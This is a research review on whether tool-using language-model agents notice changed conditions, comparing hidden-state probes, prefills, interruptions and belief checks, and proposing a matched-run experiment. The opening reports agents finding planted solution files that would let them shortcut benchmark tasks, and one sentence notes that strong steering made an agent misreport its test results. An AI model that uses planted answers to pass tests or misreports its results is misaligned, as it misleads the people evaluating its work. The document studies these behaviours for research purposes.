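Agents often come across something unexpected and carry on as planned. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents could find them, such as in a file called solution.sh. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In the simulated apps of AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of a command that returns the full solution in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%. Some of this may be restraint, since using such a file looks like cheating. But restraint doesn't easily explain why more reasoning raised the share of found solutions that gpt-oss-120b used on Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46%.

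Agents also fail to revise what they have learned. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026), agents had to work out a hidden rule that later changed without notice. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, they described the rule identically before and after the change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) altered one thing that a successful run had relied on, for example by making a directory read-only. Average success on its main set of command-line tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok in only 47.1%. An alarm that only signals a change would therefore leave much of Grok's problem unsolved.

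### Ways to use an internal signal

A developer who has a working probe still has to decide what its output should do. The main options differ in what they require and how they go wrong:

| Use | Access | Labels | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an action | Hidden states before each action | Hundreds of steps from the same agent | In a new setting it may block nearly everything, and the agent may have no better action |
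| Add a warning or prefill | Hidden states and control of the context | Hundreds of graded tasks | The model ignores the text, or follows it when it is wrong |
| Stop and restart | Hidden states during the run | Finished runs, ideally several per task | It abandons hard tasks, or runs that would have succeeded |
| Correct the output threshold | Output scores | Examples for each prompt wording | It can't help when the scores don't rank the cases |
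| Steer | Permission to change hidden states | Contrasting sets of text | It disturbs other behaviour |
| Fine-tune | The weights | Often thousands of cases | The model learns the training setting and little else |

Most developers use commercial models through an interface that does not expose hidden states, so they can't use probes. They may still be able to correct a threshold if the interface returns token probabilities. Correcting the threshold would have helped the earlier decision model in ALFWorld, but not on phones.

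Steering is a poor fit for rare events because a constant push towards "something is wrong" also acts on the steps where nothing is wrong. A probe would have to switch it on and off, and even then the direction wouldn't identify what had changed. The earlier experiment with "task badness" also showed that strong steering can make an agent misreport its test results.

Fine-tuning is a useful comparison because it doesn't need an internal signal. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 8,000 command-line tasks. Replacing half of these with altered versions of the other half raised success on new altered tasks from 11.1% to 29.5%, and on the unaltered versions from 56.9% to 59.8%. Training the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success on the new altered tasks further, to 37.9%. On a harder set of altered tasks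 from another source, however, the altered training data raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Narrow training can have the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld. The specialised copy solved more tasks in one attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but fewer within ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%). It also used the planted solutions less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%).

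### A probe's verdict written into the reply

The most thorough test of a prefill is on a simpler decision, whether to use a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 18 simulated environments in which a model might need a tool because a calculation is too large, it doesn't know a fact, or a procedure has too many steps to trace reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. For example, an easy task is to name the capital of France, and a hard one is to give the year of an invented treaty.

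The researchers had each of six models answer tasks without tools and labelled the tasks it got wrong as needing a tool. They joined the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt into one vector, and trained a logistic regression on 900 tasks to predict the label. On 2,250 new tasks, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across the models. With only 90 training tasks, it still exceeded 0.81 for every model.

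The models' own decisions were much less selective. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive cut its calls from 2,118 to 484 but lowered its accuracy by 18.5 points, because it also stopped calling tools it needed. When asked to reason about the choice first, the two Llama models said they would use a tool but almost never produced a valid call. This was a formatting failure, so we can infer little from it about what they knew.

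Sun and colleagues used the probe to start the reply:

1. The model reads the prompt as usual, and the probe turns its hidden states into a probability that a tool is necessary. This adds less than a millisecond.
2. If the probability is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question."
3. The model continues from that sentence and can still act against it.

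With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, prefill | Tool calls, normal | Tool calls, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

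On average, the method reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The effect on accuracy differed between models, with a loss of 9.8 points for the smaller Llama and a gain of 5.2 points for the larger one.

The gain for Llama 3.3 70B probably has little to do with the probe. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 makes many more replies start with the sentence about solving the task directly, yet the model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2%, and its tool calls only fell from 2,976 to 2,804. The model seems to have benefited from starting with either sentence while mostly ignoring the content. Sun and colleagues also tried forcing the reply to begin as a final answer or as a tool call. The model then had to follow the probe's decision even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell from 79.0% at the lowest threshold to 33.9% at the highest.

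For the Qwen models, the verdict did matter. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same two sentences but used other signals to choose between them. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% when they asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools, and 85.6% when they used the probability that its reply would begin with a tool call. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 900 tasks raised accuracy to 91.3%, but neither this nor training on 6,000 examples reduced the number of tool calls.

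The probe may mostly detect how difficult a task is. Multiplying numbers in the trillions looks hard, and Sun and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the tasks. They acknowledge that surface cues could contribute. A probe trained just to separate easy tasks from hard ones did somewhat worse than the original, with 82.2% accuracy at 0.47 calls per task versus 84.8% at 0.46. When they applied the original probe to six sets of search questions without retraining, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

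A difficulty signal is close to what a developer wants for deciding about tools. It would be of little use for noticing changed conditions, because the task stays the same when conditions change. The probe also reads the prompt before the agent acts, so someone would have to build and test a version that reads each new observation.

### Rare changes and false alarms

Changes are rare in most runs, and this makes alarms much less reliable than a probe's accuracy suggests. If a share π of steps contain a real change, and the detector raises an alarm on a share h of those and a share f of the others, then

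share of alarms that are correct = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 20 of which contain a real change, and the detector catches 80% of the changes:

| | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Changes caught | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Correct share of alarms | 14% | 62% |

These two detectors look similar when measured by AUROC, with values of about 0.93 and 0.99 if the scores for both kinds of step follow bell curves of the same width.

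Many experiments avoid this problem by making failures common. The phone gate described earlier caught 75% of failed steps but also blocked 27% of successful ones. In its simulated test, the decisive tap failed 40% of the time. If steps fail at that rate, 65% of the alarms from a gate like this are correct. If only 2% of steps fail, about 5% of its alarms are correct.

False alarms also build up over a run. If they occur independently, an agent that takes 50 steps is almost certain to get at least one when the false alarm rate is 10% per step, and has about a 40% chance when the rate is 1%. Requiring two alarms in a row would help if false alarms were independent. But if the probe reacts to a long error log that stays in the context, it will probably raise another false alarm at the next step.

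How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what the agent does after each alarm. Checking a directory after all 114 alarms in the first column would take 114 extra steps, but restarting the task each time would be impractical.

### When an interruption does harm

Even a correct alarm can make things worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compared runs with and without interruptions. Let p be the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then

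change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). An agent that usually succeeds has few runs to rescue and many to ruin.

The detector was a small language model that read the text of the run and predicted whether the run would fail. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, every version of the intervention lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% or less. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most about 4 percentage points on the same questions. On ALFWorld, the warnings raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

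Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating the three quantities on about 50 tasks before using an alarm. In their ALFWorld pilot, 89% of runs failed, and the intervention rescued about 12% of those and ruined about 56% of the rest. At these rates, the formula predicts that intervening helps overall only if more than 82% of runs fail. For the pilot, it predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the best result observed. The 56% is a rough estimate because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded in each pass without help.

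The detector's AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate how well it recognised failing runs. The score comes from 21 test tasks and compares steps from different tasks, so task difficulty may account for much of it. A better detector might have ruined fewer runs, but one with 14 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion predicted failure no better.

Agents also correct many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs by agents that browse websites, edit documents and use desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) before the run ended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

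Agents usually recovered quickly, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest recovery took 78. In 172 cases the agent recovered without visibly recognising the error. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may eventually choose the right product without remarking that it was repeating itself.

These figures suggest that it is better to wait a few steps before interrupting an agent, as long as its next action can be undone. Waiting makes no sense when the agent is about to buy something or delete a file, because a single wrong action may be permanent. The harm from waiting is also hard to estimate from the data, because the errors that agents quickly repair are probably easier to fix than the others. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when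 they recovered from none. Recovering from one error evidently helps little if another still blocks the task.

An alternative to a fixed delay is to predict which errors will persist. Duan and colleagues combined a language model's judgment with classifiers trained on the text and screenshots of earlier errors. For the three agents they tested, this method caught 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would not repair. The agent would have repaired about 30% of the flagged errors without help. They did not run interventions, so it isn't known whether the agents would have completed more tasks if helped with the flagged errors. They also didn't use the acting models' hidden states. A probe of those states might improve the predictions, but it would have to predict whether the agent will recover, not just detect an error.

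### What the agent should do next

When Singh and colleagues added an exact description of the changes to the task instructions, agents recovered, on average, 71.7% of the success rate they had lost. But these agents had the description from the start and could plan around the changes. With a probe that produces one number partway through a run, the agent would still have to find out what had changed.

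Telling the agent to look around may not be enough. Wang and colleagues required agents to run a minimum number of tests of the hidden rule. The average number of different tests rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2.0 points. When the agents could instead keep the results of cases they had already answered, the average score rose by 9.4 points. The agents could often use good evidence, but they seem to have been poor at choosing which tests to run.

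A more useful response is to check one specific belief. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, keep a list of what the agent believes about its environment, such as where an object is or whether a tool is available. Before each action, their method gives every belief a priority:

priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + the agent's uncertainty

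If the highest priority exceeds a threshold, the agent looks up the true value, corrects its list and plans again. In three simulated environments, agents that made these checks ended the run with a substantially more accurate picture of the environment than agents that didn't. Song and Cai point out that this is different from completing the task, because each check uses a step that could have gone towards the goal. Checks in their simulations also always return the true value, which real tools don't always do.

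No one seems to have combined this with a hidden-state alarm, but the two would work well together. When the alarm fired, the agent would use the first two terms of the priority to choose what to check. For example, if the alarm fired during a file transfer, the agent would first confirm that the destination folder was still writable. A false alarm would then waste one lookup instead of a whole run. The alarm would also have to work better than a fixed schedule of checks, which needs no access to the model.

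### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have probed a tool-using agent's hidden states while a rule changed in the middle of its task. The closest study, Zeng and Wang's *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), used a simple learning game. Models saw one of four nonsense words at a time, such as "baf", and chose left or right. A correct choice earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. At unannounced points, the correct choice reversed for all four words. A model that had learned that the answers reverse together could switch all its choices after a single error, while one that had only memorised the answers would have to relearn each word.

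Models from the Llama and Qwen families sometimes switched after a single error, and larger models did so more often. In those sessions, their middle and later layers represented the rule currently in force in a similar way across different choices and rewards. When Zeng and Wang trained the later layers to arrange their states like this, the share of sessions with such quick switching became 2.7 times as large, which suggests that the arrangement helps. But they studied how models represent the current rule, not how they detect the moment it changes. A reader could also often have worked out the rule from the text, which contained every choice and reward.

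A smaller experiment suggests that probes might recover less information about an environment's state in long runs. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) had language models act in an environment that kept a count without showing it, and tested whether a probe could read the count from the models' hidden states. The count had five possible values, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 20%. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter model reached 61% after 8 steps, but was only 9 points above guessing after 24 steps. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter model was 14 points above guessing after 24 steps. The models could not write out their reasoning, though doing so might have helped them keep count.

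Suitable test environments already exist, including AdaExploreBench and the altered command-line tasks. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) has agents work out which objects produce an effect, then silently changes the rule after a set number of successes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) also changes one rule partway through, but tells the agent in advance. It therefore tests whether an agent can find a change it is looking for. That warning would have to be removed to test whether agents notice the change unprompted.

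The experiment needs matched runs. A researcher would let an agent learn how a tool behaves, save the run, and continue it once with a change and once without. This alone isn't enough, because the two observations differ in wording and a probe could learn the wording. The remedy is to use two rules and cross them. Suppose a build tool saves its files in folder A in half of the runs and in folder B in the other half:

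| Earlier behaviour | Latest file is in A | Latest file is in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always saved in A | No change | Change |
| Always saved in B | Change | No change |

Each observation and each history now appears equally often with and without a change, so neither predicts the label on its own. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the observation with the history, or has computed something that follows from that comparison.

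One such by-product is repetition. The latest folder name repeats earlier text in the cells without a change and is new in the others. The set should therefore include changes that show up as repetition, such as a counter that used to rise with every call and has stopped. A probe that detects only new text would classify the stopped counter as no change and the rising counter as a change. The set should also include harmless surprises, such as a differently worded success message, and single glitches after which the old rule still holds. The baselines would be input surprise, a classifier trained on the full text, and asking the model directly whether anything has changed.

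The probe should read the hidden state at the last token of the observation, before the agent writes about it. Only runs in which the agent was already acting on the old rule should count, because otherwise the observation would not violate an expectation. The researcher would hold out whole tasks from training and calculate the AUROC by comparing only continuations of the same task. If the probe ranks 60% of matched pairs correctly, about 200 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing its performance from guessing. If it ranks 55% correctly, nearly 800 pairs would be needed.

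Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues provide a good model for the technical checks. In their tests of coding agents, they replayed the exact stored tokens and confirmed that the scoring method found a planted feature containing the outcome. They also ran the method on random noise and shuffled labels, which should contain no signal. These checks are especially important if the main result is negative, because a faulty pipeline can also produce an AUROC of 0.5.

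The most informative runs would be those where the agent continues with its old plan after conditions change. If the probe detects the change in these runs, the agent has a signal it isn't using, and an alarm could help. An alarm would add little if the probe succeeds only when the agent adapts anyway. A final test would have the alarm trigger checks of the environment in live runs, and compare the results with those from the same number of checks at random steps.
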